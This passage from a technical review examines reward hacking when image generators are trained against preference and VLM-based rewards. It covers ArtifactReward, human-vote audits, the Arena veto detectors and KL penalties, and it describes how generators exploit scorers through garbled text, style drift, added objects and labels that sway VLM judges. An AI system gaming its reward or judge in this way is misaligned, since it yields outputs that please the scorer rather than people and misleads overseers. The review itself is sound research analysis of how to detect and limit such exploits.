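Random guessing would usually get between 87 and 115 of the 202 pairs right. HPS falls inside that range. The aesthetic predictor and MANIQA fall below it, so they probably tend to score the defective pictures higher, at least in this collection.

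HPS and the detector both have accuracies near 0.5, but for different reasons. HPS almost always scores one picture higher than the other, and is wrong nearly half the time. The detector ties on 143 pairs because both pictures contain the named objects. On the other 59 pairs it is right 46 times, or 78% of the time, which is about as good as ArtifactReward.

In an idealised form of policy-gradient training, the share $q$ of defective pictures changes at the rate

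$$\frac{dq}{dt}=q(1-q)\left(\bar A_{\text{defective}}-\bar A_{\text{sound}}\right),$$

where $\bar A$ is the average advantage of each kind of picture. If a scorer is at chance because its errors cancel out, or because it ties, the difference in brackets is close to zero and the share of defective pictures stays where it is. Near-chance accuracy therefore explains why training doesn't remove defects, and agrees with the nearly unchanged EvalAlign scores. It doesn't explain an increase. For that, defective pictures would need to score higher on average, perhaps because bolder and busier pictures score well and contain more mistakes, or the weight updates would have to damage the generator directly.

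Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the two scores in a pair are. In all four pairs that Hong and colleagues print with scores, HPS scored the defective picture higher, by margins from 0.0015 to 0.062. A few large errors in one direction could raise the number of defects even if the scorer ranked slightly more than half of the pairs correctly. For training, the average score difference between sound and defective pictures would be more useful than accuracy.

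### How the prompt search built ArtifactReward

To counter these exploits, Hong and colleagues add a reward for the absence of defects. For this reward, called ArtifactReward, they ask the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image has artifacts and use the probability of "no" as the score. They leave the VLM's weights unchanged.

What they optimised was the wording of the instruction that the VLM receives with each picture. The search began with "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?" and used about 200 pictures that people had labelled. With $y=1$ for a defective picture and $y=0$ for a sound one, it looked for the wording that maximised

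$$y\log p_{\text{yes}}+(1-y)\log(1-p_{\text{yes}})$$

across the labelled pictures. This measure penalises a confident wrong answer much more than a hesitant one. If the VLM gives a sound picture a 0.9 probability of containing artifacts, the term is $\log 0.1=-2.3$. At 0.6 it is only $\log 0.4=-0.9$.

In each round, the search collects pictures that the VLM misjudges under an instruction. A language model examines samples of these errors, describes what the instruction may have missed and writes new versions. The search then scores the old and new instructions together and keeps the best few for the next round. Hong and colleagues print one resulting instruction, which directs the VLM to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements.

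This takes far fewer resources than training a new reward model on hundreds of thousands of votes, and the search can be repeated when a new kind of defect appears. However, the published accuracies don't include one for the starting instruction, so we can't tell how much the search helped. Simply asking a VLM about artifacts might beat HPS even without the search.

The accuracy of 0.80 may also be too high, because the paper doesn't state that the roughly 200 pictures used to tune the instruction were separate from the 202 test pairs. If they overlapped, the search could have picked wording that happened to suit the test. The effect would probably be limited, since a few sentences can't store the answers for hundreds of pictures. If the search had chosen the best of 50 equally good instructions by their accuracy on the test pairs, luck would have added about 6 percentage points. The true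 accuracy would then be about 0.74, still above ImageReward's 0.68. But ArtifactReward could do much worse on pictures from a different generator, which this test doesn't cover.

### Results with and without ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues then trained the generators again with ArtifactReward added to each setting. Their main benchmark, from *WISE* (Niu, Ning and colleagues, 2025), has 1,000 prompts that require some knowledge of the world. For example, a generator given "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should draw mooncakes. GPT-4o scores each picture 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. The three averages are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The overall score, WiScore, weights consistency at 70%, realism at 20% and aesthetic quality at 10%.

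In the table below, arrows show the change when ArtifactReward was added.

| Training reward | Realism, 1B | WiScore, 1B | Realism, 7B | WiScore, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.355 | 0.278 | 0.547 | 0.469 |
| HPS | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.359 → 0.380 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.451 → 0.488 |
| Detector | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.329 → 0.382 | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.469 → 0.494 |
| ORM | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.370 → 0.396 | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.485 → 0.512 |
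| HPS + detector | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.379 → 0.401 | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.516 → 0.523 |

Without ArtifactReward, HPS raised the 1B generator's realism from 0.355 to 0.452, and consistency and aesthetic quality also rose. On the 7B generator, it raised aesthetic quality from 0.553 to 0.653 but lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and consistency from 0.434 to 0.416. ArtifactReward's effect was similar on both models, but the effect of HPS was not, although Hong and colleagues write that the 7B results mirror those for the 1B model.

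If GPT-4o's scores are used as a proxy for human judgement, the 7B generator trained on HPS meets the strict definition of reward hacking, because its WiScore fell below that of the untrained version. None of the 1B runs meet it. This may be because many of a weak generator's pictures have flaws that lower even their HPS scores, so almost any sensible reward improves it. A stronger generator makes fewer such mistakes, so more of its remaining potential HPS gains come from colour and style. Two generators aren't enough to establish this pattern, but if it holds, experiments on small models understate the problem.

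Even the larger model is weak by current standards. On the same benchmark, Niu and colleagues gave Janus-Pro-7B 0.35, while *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) lists 0.80 for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. Hong and colleagues report 0.469 for the untrained 7B generator, well above 0.35, so the scores in their paper are best compared only with one another. Scores on the benchmark also depend heavily on how the prompts are worded. When Niu and colleagues replaced the indirect prompts with direct ones, such as "Carnation" for the plant often given on Mother's Day, Janus-Pro-7B's score rose to 0.71.

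ArtifactReward raised realism, as judged by GPT-4o, in all eight comparisons, by between 0.056 and 0.186. With 1,000 pictures per generator, chance differences would rarely exceed about 0.045, so chance probably doesn't explain these gains. It could explain the gains in consistency, which range from about zero to 0.025, although seven of the eight are positive. For the 7B generator trained on HPS, higher realism accounts for almost the entire gain in WiScore, and a drop in aesthetic quality cancels the small gain from consistency.

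Higher realism scores may not mean fewer defects. Niu and colleagues reserve the top realism mark for pictures that could pass as real photographs, so a well-drawn painting would lose points too. ArtifactReward may have raised realism partly by undoing the heavy colour and stylisation that HPS encourages. Aesthetic quality did fall when ArtifactReward was added to HPS, from 0.612 to 0.547 on the 1B generator and from 0.653 to 0.582 on the 7B one. Hong and colleagues accept this drop in exchange for less exaggerated colour.

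Results on two other benchmarks are mostly consistent with this. On EvalAlign, adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised the 1B generator's score from 0.757 to 0.930 and the 7B generator's from 0.854 to 1.068, far larger changes than any of the original rewards had produced. On LLM4LLM, which uses two fine-tuned language models as judges, most scores rose slightly, but perceived quality fell from 0.462 to 0.456 for the 7B generator trained on HPS plus ArtifactReward.

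All three benchmarks use models as judges, and Hong and colleagues report no human votes on the trained generators' pictures. Niu and colleagues report that WiScore matched human judgments more closely than other automatic measures did. They also replaced GPT-4o with two other VLMs, and their ranking of generators barely changed. But they tested ordinary generators, not ones trained to satisfy a VLM. Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4o may miss the same defects, in which case a generator trained against the first would also score higher with the second.

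### Whether a generator could exploit ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues didn't test what happens when a generator trains against ArtifactReward for much longer. ArtifactReward already preferred the defective picture in 39 of the 202 pairs, or about one in five. These errors occurred on existing pictures, and training would push the generator to make more pictures that cause such errors. The repaired CLIP encoders that Freiberger and colleagues tested are a discouraging precedent, since they rejected the old fooling pictures but gave high scores to newly optimised ones.

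The wording of the instruction suggests two likely exploits. The VLM must ignore deliberate styles and surreal elements, so a generator could reduce the penalty for a deformed hand by drawing the whole picture in a style where the deformity looks intended. A generator could also leave things out, because a plain object on an empty background has few places for an artifact to appear. ArtifactReward's question doesn't include the prompt, so only the other rewards would discourage these omissions, and the detector and ORM already favour plain scenes. A generator might also add written labels, since the label "Reference Image" raised VLM judges' scores in tests by Hwang and colleagues.

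The gains in realism on the benchmarks suggest that exploits like these hadn't become dominant by the end of the published runs. To find out when they would, one could continue training while ArtifactReward's score rises and have people count defects in unlabelled pictures from each checkpoint. An independent defect detector could cover more checkpoints at lower cost. *MagicMirror* (2025) provides one, trained on a large collection of pictures in which people had labelled the artifacts. Its training also used GRPO and needed a reward designed to keep the detector from hacking it.

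## Human votes and failure audits on generators trained by preference rewards

Hong and colleagues used only benchmarks scored by models. A few other teams have asked people to judge generators trained on preference rewards, which tests more directly whether raising the score has lowered image quality.

### What people thought of the trained generators

In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev against HPS v2.1, an update of HPS v2. They used two reward-gradient methods, ReFL and a variant of DRaFT, and one policy-gradient method, DanceGRPO. For each of 500 prompts, five trained annotators then rated pictures as excellent, good, pass or fail.

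| Training method | HPS v2.1 | PickScore | Rated excellent overall | Rated excellent for realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 22.67 | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| DRaFT variant | 0.296 | 22.93 | 4.7% | 8.3% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 3.7% | 5.3% |

All three methods raised the HPS score, as well as PickScore and ImageReward, which weren't used in training. A developer relying on those last two scores would have approved all three generators, but people gave each of them fewer excellent ratings than the original generator. The drop for the DRaFT variant is small enough to be chance, and a count of excellent ratings doesn't show how the worst pictures changed.

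Shen and colleagues trained a generator with their own method, which scores each picture twice, once with a wanted quality such as realism added to the prompt and once with an unwanted one, and rewards the difference. People liked this generator best, rating 29.4% of its pictures excellent, although its HPS score stayed at 0.289.

Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Arena-T2I Hard*, collected 1,899 votes on versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Each vote compared some version with the same anchor, a generator trained on PickScore plus a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the prompt. Nobody compared the preference-trained versions directly with the untrained one, but the votes allow an estimate. Under the formula that preference rewards use, the odds divide:

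$$\text{odds}(A\text{ beats untrained})=\frac{\text{odds}(\text{anchor beats untrained})}{\text{odds}(\text{anchor beats }A)}.$$

The anchor won 425 of 760 votes against the untrained generator (odds of 1.27) and 119 of 189 against the version trained on HPSv3 (odds of 1.70). The HPSv3 version should therefore beat the untrained generator at odds of 0.75 (1.27 divided by 1.70), or 43% of the time.

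| Reward | Anchor's wins in the vote | Estimated win rate against untrained, by people | Win rate against untrained, by Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 154 of 274 | 50% | 52.2% |
| HPSv3 | 119 of 189 | 43% | 32.9% |
| Four rewards added together | 170 of 242 | 35% | 38.2% |
| ImageReward | 213 of 223 | 6% | 32.8% |

Allowing for chance, the estimate for HPSv3 ranges from 35% to 51%, so that version was probably but not certainly worse than the untrained generator. The versions trained on ImageReward and on the four added rewards were clearly worse. Training on PickScore made no detectable difference. Gemini ranked the anchor above every opponent, as people did, but badly underestimated how much people disliked the ImageReward version.

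The HPSv3 run included a KL penalty, but over 1,000 training steps its checklist score, which measures how much of the prompt appears in the picture, fell by about 14% while its reward rose by 33%. The damage also depended on the generator. In FLUX.1-dev comparisons judged by Gemini rather than by people, the version trained with PickScore beat the original 60.8% of the time, and the version trained with HPSv3 was about even with the original.

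### A larger reward model on stronger generators

In later work on FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4, Ban and colleagues tested a much better reward model, which helps show whether these failures are limited to old or small ones. Several of the team work for Arena, which runs a public website where visitors enter a prompt, compare pictures from two unnamed generators and vote. The team fitted a 27-billion-parameter VLM to about 5 million of these votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on pictures from more than 100 generators. They filtered out careless voters, and they randomly shifted each picture's colours and added slight noise so that the model would depend less on such details.

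They then trained each generator against either this Arena reward or PickScore, using a small KL penalty and 150 updates of 1,152 images each. These are the runs in which quality on FLUX.2-dev fell while both rewards kept rising. The table gives each run's win rate against the untrained generator, at the best of five saved checkpoints. It also includes runs with extra rewards, explained in the following paragraphs.

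| Generator and rewards | Gemini 3.5 Flash, Arena reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash, PickScore | GPT-5.4, Arena reward | GPT-5.4, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev, preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| FLUX.2-dev, with checklist | 58.9% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 53.7% |
| FLUX.2-dev, with checklist and constraints | 64.2% | 58.1% | 56.1% | 61.1% |
| Ideogram 4, preference only | 26.6% | 33.4% | 28.5% | 40.3% |
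| Ideogram 4, with checklist | 40.1% | 52.4% | 57.9% | 45.1% |
| Ideogram 4, with checklist and constraints | 55.3% | 53.7% | 62.3% | 52.5% |

With 1,000 prompts, chance could shift the FLUX.2-dev figures by about 2.5 points either way. The two judges' results differ by more than that on the Arena reward alone, and by almost 18 points on Ideogram 4 with the checklist, so a single VLM judge is unreliable for measuring small differences between rewards. Under both judges, though, neither preference reward clearly improved either generator when used alone.

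Ban and colleagues chose the checkpoints with Gemini on the same 1,000 prompts, so Gemini's columns slightly favour every trained generator. As a check, they also ran the chosen checkpoints on 791 prompts from another benchmark, where preference-only training won 52.7% and the run with checklist and constraints won 56.3%. The gap was much smaller than on the Arena prompts, probably because these prompts are simpler and contain fewer details that a generator could omit.

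Ideogram 4 degraded far more than FLUX.2-dev, even though all its runs included an extra reward for legible text. It started as the better generator, so it may have had more quality to lose, as in Hong and colleagues' comparison of a small and a larger generator. The two runs also used different learning rates and KL penalties, which could explain some of the difference.

Adding more rewards of the older kinds didn't help. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev with a published recipe that combines PickScore, HPS v2 and CLIPScore throughout and briefly adds rewards for object accuracy and legible text. The resulting model won only 29.0% of comparisons judged by Gemini and 39.6% of those judged by GPT-5.4. A model trained on the checklist alone won 36.6% and 36.7%. Its pictures lost detail and often left out the scenery or style that the prompt requested.

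The checklist and a preference reward each did badly alone but well together, most likely because each penalises exploits that the other rewards. Leaving out a requested object lowers the checklist score, and a washed-out picture lowers the preference score. But combining them also led the generator to add objects to make the requested content unmistakable. When prompted to show toys only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

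To discourage such additions, the team wrote 26,000 further questions about what a picture should not contain. They applied these constraints only to prompts that a language model had labelled strict, about 3,100 of the 10,000. A prompt for a logo with no background is strict, for example, while one for an Impressionist country road allows a passer-by or some flowers. When they applied the constraints to every prompt instead, the win rate with the Arena reward dropped from 64.2% to 60.5%, and in one example the whole background turned flat white. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts themselves and agreed with the language model on 89.5% of them.

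### The audit of 205 failures

After this first round, Ban and colleagues inspected 205 failures of their best FLUX.2-dev checkpoint and found two recurring exploits. The generator added unrequested garbled text, such as strings of meaningless letters on a napkin. It also drifted towards photorealism. When a prompt asked for the storybook style of the illustrator Elsa Beskow, the untrained generator produced that style, but the trained one produced something close to a photograph.

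The garbled text was probably not new to the generator. FLUX.2's official instructions for expanding prompts warn that the model produces gibberish on signs and labels unless the prompt specifies the words. Training may have made an existing fault more common.

*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* reports the opposite drift, towards animation, while the held-out PickScore stalled or declined. A detector for excessive photorealism would have missed this, so developers can't reuse one audit's findings for a different reward without checking that they still apply.

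The paper doesn't describe how the team conducted the audit or how many of the 205 failures showed each exploit. The checkpoint had 204 clear losses to the untrained generator on the 1,000 prompts, so the failures were probably roughly the same set of images. If so, the audit could find exploits only in images that Gemini judged worse than the untrained generator's. It would have missed any exploit that misled Gemini as well as the reward, because those images would have counted as wins.

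### Detectors that can only take reward away

The team turned each finding into a question for a VLM. To detect garbled text, they asked whether each picture was free of misspelled, meaningless or needlessly repeated writing. To detect photorealism, they showed the VLM each picture beside the untrained generator's version and asked which looked more photographic. They ran this second detector only when the prompt specified a style other than photography.

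The detectors then act as a veto on the preference reward. Let $z$ be a picture's preference score after standardisation, so that 0 is the average for the batch. Let $r_h$ be 1 if detector $h$ finds its fault and 0 otherwise, and let $g_h$ be 1 if that fault matters for the prompt. The new preference score is

$$\bar z=z-v\,\max(z,0),\qquad v=\max_h\,g_h r_h.$$

If a picture has a preference score of 1.5 but contains garbled writing on a napkin, its preference score drops to 0. If the score was already −0.8, it stays at −0.8. A picture with no detected fault keeps its score, and the checklist and constraint scores are added as before.

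As an alternative, Ban and colleagues made passing the detectors an additional reward, with the same weight as the others, but this did much worse.

| Use of the detectors | Gemini, Arena reward | Gemini, PickScore | GPT-5.4, Arena reward | GPT-5.4, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | 63.5% | 57.1% | 56.7% | 58.5% |
| Added as a reward | 52.6% | 41.9% | 47.3% | 41.1% |

When passing a detector earns points, a generator can raise its total without making a better picture. It could avoid lettering, even on a shop sign that needs some, or make every illustration flatter than the original. Under the veto, $\bar z$ is never greater than $z$, so the most a generator can gain by satisfying a detector is to keep the picture's preference score. This argument is convincing, but the team doesn't describe what the pictures from the additive run looked like, so whether they contained such exploits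 is unknown.

The veto only partly removes the incentive to use the original exploits. A vetoed picture still counts as average on preference, so it may still beat rivals that scored below average. A generator can also keep the full score by producing a version of the exploit that the detector misses, such as lettering too small for the VLM to read. The Arena reward, the checklists and the detectors all use the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, so they may well miss the same things.

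Restricting each detector to relevant prompts mattered with one reward and hardly at all with the other. With the Arena reward, running every detector on every prompt lowered the win rate by 7.6 points according to Gemini and 6.7 according to GPT-5.4. With PickScore, Gemini found almost no difference. (The paper's text gives the two Arena differences as 10.9 and 9.4 points, which doesn't match its own table.)

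Adding the veto also didn't raise the overall win rate, which was 64.2% without the detectors and 63.5% with them, a difference well within chance. The two generators often failed on different prompts. One had 204 clear losses and the other 234, but they shared only 92. Clean lettering accounted for 9% of the veto run's wins and 3% of the other's. The detectors seem to have fixed some failures and introduced others. Counts of garbled text and misplaced photorealism with and without the detectors would show how well they worked on their targets, but the team didn't publish any.

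To combine the strengths of the two generators, the team averaged the small sets of weights that training had added to each:

$$\Delta\theta=\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta_{\text{no detectors}}+\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta_{\text{veto}}.$$

With Gemini as the judge, the averaged generator won 66.0% of comparisons with the Arena reward and 62.6% with PickScore. Averaging two checkpoints from the veto run alone gave 64.4% and 56.1%, so at least with PickScore, most of the benefit came from combining different rewards.

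### Live votes on Arena

Ban and colleagues then entered some of their generators on Arena, where visitors compared them blind with generators already on the site. Arena converts the votes into Elo scores, and a generator with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time.

| Generator | Arena score | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev, untrained | 1132.8 | ±14 |
| FLUX.2-dev, before the detectors | 1190.3 | not given |
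| FLUX.2-dev, after the veto and averaging | 1202.1 | ±13 |
| Ideogram 4, untrained | 1204 | ±4 |
| Ideogram 4, with checklist and constraints | 1223.5 | ±13 |

In human votes, the final FLUX.2-dev leads the untrained version by 69 points, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The win rate was 57.2% with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 66.0% with Gemini. Ideogram 4 gained 19.5 points in human votes, a win rate of about 53%, compared with 55.3% from Gemini and 62.3% from GPT-5.4. People thus confirmed that both generators had improved, but the VLM judges' win rates could overstate the improvement.

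These votes are good evidence that training on a preference reward can improve a strong generator when other rewards constrain it, but much weaker evidence about the anti-hacking measures. Of the 69 points, 57 came before the team introduced any detector. The remaining 12 are within the margin of error, and they combine the effects of the veto and the averaging, because voters never judged the veto run on its own.

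Arena's visitors also did not see the generators trained on a preference reward alone, so the evidence that those generators got worse comes from VLM judgments. The human votes on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium make a similar decline on FLUX.2-dev more believable, but they involved PickScore and HPSv3 rather than the Arena reward. Ban and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, and a different random seed might change some of the closer comparisons.

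A different problem is that Arena was used for both training and testing. The reward model learned from votes on the site, the training prompts came from its users, and its users then judged the result. If Arena's visitors vote quickly and favour striking pictures, the reward model will have learned that preference and the final generator will score higher because of it. The scores therefore show that the generator pleases people who vote on Arena, but other groups, such as professional illustrators, might rank it differently.

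### Comparing checkpoints and inspecting losses

Human checks can limit reward hacking at several points in training. The oldest check is choosing when to stop training, which Black and colleagues did for DDPO by looking through saved checkpoints. *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (2024) similarly describes tuning each method's learning rate while checking sample images for blur and odd patterns.

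Looking at samples is quick but catches only obvious damage. Human votes are more sensitive, but many are needed. If a checkpoint's true win rate against the untrained generator has dropped to 40%, about 190 votes give an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a drop to 45% with the same probability takes about 780. Testing five checkpoints for the smaller drop would take about 3,900 votes, twice as many as the *Arena-T2I Hard* study collected. This is presumably why Ban and colleagues used VLMs to choose checkpoints and saved human votes for the finished generators.

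Choosing a checkpoint also can't fix the problem when a reward does harm from the start, as PickScore alone did on FLUX.2-dev according to Gemini. A developer would learn from the comparison to discard the run, but not how to get a better one. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) makes the same objection to early stopping in general, saying that it prevents collapse without addressing the cause.

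Inspecting losses, as in the audit of 205 failures, helps find their cause. It needs far fewer pictures than a vote, since an exploit present in a tenth of the failures will almost certainly appear among the first 50. The inspection should also include some random wins, to catch exploits that the automatic judge scores highly. Small sets of human labels can also guide a detector's wording, as they did for ArtifactReward.

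### Fresh labels on the generator's current pictures

A more thorough remedy is to correct the reward model. People label pictures from the trained generator, developers retrain the reward model on these labels, and the generator's training continues against the new version. *Seedream 2.0* (2025), a report on a generator for Chinese and English prompts, describes repeating this cycle with a "bad-case-aware" reward model. It doesn't give the number of labels or the interval between rounds. Its main evidence that this stage of training worked is that scores from all its reward models rose steadily, which would also happen during reward hacking.

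*HERO* (2024) presents a much smaller version for a single prompt. In each round, a person marks the good pictures in a batch and picks the best one. Training uses these choices directly to update the score.

Labelling the current generator's pictures matters because exploits can be too rare to find before training. In the turtle example, the written "6" was initially 10,000 times rarer than the correct picture. People labelling 500 of the reference model's pictures for that prompt would have about a 95% chance of never seeing the exploit. After training with a weak penalty, they would find it by labelling a handful of pictures.

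Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, work out how large this advantage can be. In their simplest model there is one good output and $K$ different bad ones, which the score overrates and which together have probability $\epsilon$ under the reference model. A label corrects the score only for the output it concerns. To correct all the bad outputs with probability at least $1-\delta$, their method needs about

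$$2(K+1)\log\frac{K}{\delta}$$

labels, whatever the value of $\epsilon$. With 100 bad outputs and $\delta=0.05$, that is about 1,500. If the bad outputs make up one in a thousand of the reference model's outputs, 71,000 labels on its ordinary outputs would still probably leave some of them uncorrected. A real reward model generalises from one picture to similar ones, so both numbers would be smaller in practice.

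The method samples outputs from a model already optimised against the flawed score, giving extra weight to less likely outputs because they might become common once the score is corrected. In experiments on clinical notes and on flattery by language models, labelling these samples reduced reward hacking, whereas labelling the original model's outputs did not. The weighting requires the probability of each finished output, which language models provide but flow-matching generators do not. A developer of image generators could still apply the main idea by training a trial copy against the current reward and labelling its pictures.

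### How often to check

No published study appears to measure how often an image generator needs such checks. The closest evidence comes from studies of language models that used larger reward models in place of human judges.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of training on a small language model. In each round, they collected new labels on answers to 1,000 instructions, refitted the reward model and trained the language model against it. The gap between the proxy reward and the simulated human judgement narrowed with each round, but by less after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Refitting the reward model on the labels from every round worked better than using only the newest ones.

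*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that training longer before each refit of the reward model gave better final results. The part of the training system that predicts future rewards may need time to adjust to each new reward model. GRPO has no such part, so the result may not apply to most image generators. In the same experiments, the win rate rose from 59.7% with ordinary training to 74.4% with four rounds, and a fifth round added only half a point. The experiments tested how often to refit the reward model, not how often to ask people for new labels.

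In simulated control tasks, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) collects feedback often at the start of training and less often later, but it doesn't compare this schedule with others. The opposite schedule might make more sense for image generators, since the reward is usually most accurate at the start and gets worse as the pictures change.

Labels collected too late may not repair a model that has already over-optimised its reward. Wolf and colleagues found that each round of training improved on the last when they started every round from the original language model. When they instead continued from the over-optimised model, it deteriorated again in the second round and never recovered, even with an updated reward model. For an image generator, the equivalent would be to discard the model that had learned the exploit and train a fresh copy of the reference model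 with the corrected reward.

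## Trials of KL penalties and other limits on how far the generator moves

Correcting a reward model takes fresh human labels. Limiting how far the generator can move during training avoids that expense. The usual limit is a KL penalty, which for image generators goes back to DPOK, a policy-gradient method that Fan, Watkins and colleagues published in 2023, at about the same time as DDPO. They analysed the penalty. They didn't measure how much it reduced over-optimisation, as *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out, but later teams did.

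### What the penalty charges for

The noise that Liu and colleagues add in Flow-GRPO makes each denoising step a random draw from a normal distribution, centred on the place where the predicted direction, or velocity, leads. The trained generator and the reference model add the same amount of noise, so the KL divergence between their steps depends only on how far apart the two centres are:

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\frac{\Delta t}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t}+\frac{1}{\sigma_t}\right)^2\left\|v_\theta(x_t,t)-v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)\right\|^2.$$

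Here $v_\theta$ and $v_{\text{ref}}$ are the two predicted velocities, $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of added noise, $\Delta t$ is the step length, and $t$ runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished picture). Training therefore needs one extra prediction from the reference model at every step.

Liu and colleagues use $\sigma_t=0.7\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, which simplifies the penalty to

$$D_{\text{KL}}\approx 1.58\,\Delta t\;\frac{1-t}{t}\,\left\|v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\right\|^2.$$

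The factor $(1-t)/t$ is 9 at $t=0.1$ and 1/9 at $t=0.9$, so the same disagreement is penalized 81 times as heavily near the end of denoising as near the beginning. Early steps mostly settle the layout and late steps the fine detail, so this penalty probably restrains stray noise and texture more strongly than changes in composition.

### Flow-GRPO with and without the penalty

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on GenEval, text accuracy and PickScore. They set the KL penalty's weight $\beta$ to 0.004 for the first two rewards and 0.001 for PickScore, aiming to keep the divergence small and nearly constant during training. With the penalty, GenEval accuracy rose from 63% to 95% and text accuracy from 59% to 92%. They then repeated the runs without the penalty and scored pictures from both versions on DrawBench, a set of varied prompts.

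| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on that reward | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Text accuracy | No | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Text accuracy | Yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
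| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

For GenEval and text, the penalty prevented nearly all the damage that these scorers can detect and barely lowered the final reward, though the reward rose more slowly. Under PickScore, quality scores held up even in runs without a penalty, but in those runs the generator settled into a single style and produced nearly identical pictures from different random starts, which the penalty prevented.

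The exponential-tilt formula suggests why the penalty works so well for GenEval and text. Two pictures with the same score keep the same relative frequency as under the reference model, so at the optimum

$$p^*(x\mid\tilde R=r)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid\tilde R=r).$$

For the prompt "a photo of four apples", any picture in which the detector finds four apples gets the full reward, whether the apples lie in a kitchen or float on a blank background. A generator trained with a KL penalty should learn to draw four apples more often while keeping the kinds of backgrounds found in the reference model's correct pictures. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective preserves those backgrounds.

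A preference reward gives no such protection, because an image that exploits the reward scores higher than one that doesn't, instead of tying with it. In Ban and colleagues' runs, a KL penalty didn't prevent the decline of FLUX.2-dev under PickScore or of Stable Diffusion 3.5 under HPSv3. Flow-GRPO's results are therefore strong evidence that penalties work with rewards that check a narrow fact, but much weaker evidence that they work with rewards that predict human preferences.

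Liu and colleagues report "very little reward hacking" and acknowledge that it still occurred for certain prompts, but they relied on automatic scorers to detect it. DeQA, the scorer that shows the largest effect, barely distinguished sound pictures from defective ones in Hong and colleagues' test of 202 pairs, so steady DeQA scores can't rule out extra limbs or fused objects. The training does seem to have taught the generator to count. It trained on groups of two to four objects, and its accuracy on five or six objects rose from 13% to 48%.

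### Whether the penalty is just a way of stopping early

In Gao and colleagues' experiments on language models, a KL penalty worked much like early stopping, which needs no reference model and shortens training instead of lengthening it. If the same holds for images, developers could drop the penalty and keep an earlier checkpoint.

That would mean penalised and unpenalised runs pass through the same states at different speeds, so their pictures should be equally good whenever their training scores are equal. Liu and colleagues argue that this is false because both GenEval runs finished at 0.95 and the penalised run produced far better pictures. But they compared only the ends of the runs. The unpenalised generator may have reached 0.95 well before its last update, and its pictures may have been much less damaged at that point.

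Passaro and colleagues remove this problem by judging every run at the first saved checkpoint that reaches a chosen score. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with RAM, a method that, like DiffusionNFT, adds fresh noise to finished pictures, and they varied the strength of its KL penalty. They generated 64 pictures for each prompt and measured drift and diversity. Drift is the Fréchet distance between these pictures and the reference model's, which compares the two sets' image features statistically. Diversity is the average difference between two pictures for the same prompt according to DreamSim, which was fitted to people's judgements of visual similarity.

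When the text-rendering runs first reached an accuracy of 0.96, those with $\beta=5$ (on RAM's own scale) had drifted less than those with $\beta=2$ (137 versus 219) and had higher diversity (0.192 versus 0.128), but they had taken about twice as long to get there. On GenEval, at a score of 0.95, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 3 cut drift from 133 to 113 and raised diversity from 0.163 to 0.184, a smaller effect relative to the variation between runs. An early checkpoint from a weakly penalised run is therefore not equivalent to a later one from a strongly penalised run with the same score, at least in drift and diversity.

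The penalty can't be raised indefinitely. At $\beta=4$ on GenEval and $\beta=6$ on text, RAM no longer reached the target score with all three random seeds. (It also missed the text target at $\beta=3$ but reached it at 4 and 5, so luck played some part.)

These results don't contradict those of Gao and colleagues, who held the distance from the starting model fixed, whereas Passaro and colleagues held the training score fixed. A penalised run might reach a given score with less drift, yet produce pictures no better than those from an unpenalised run that drifted equally far. Neither team had people compare pictures from both kinds of run at matched scores, which would be needed to settle the matter.

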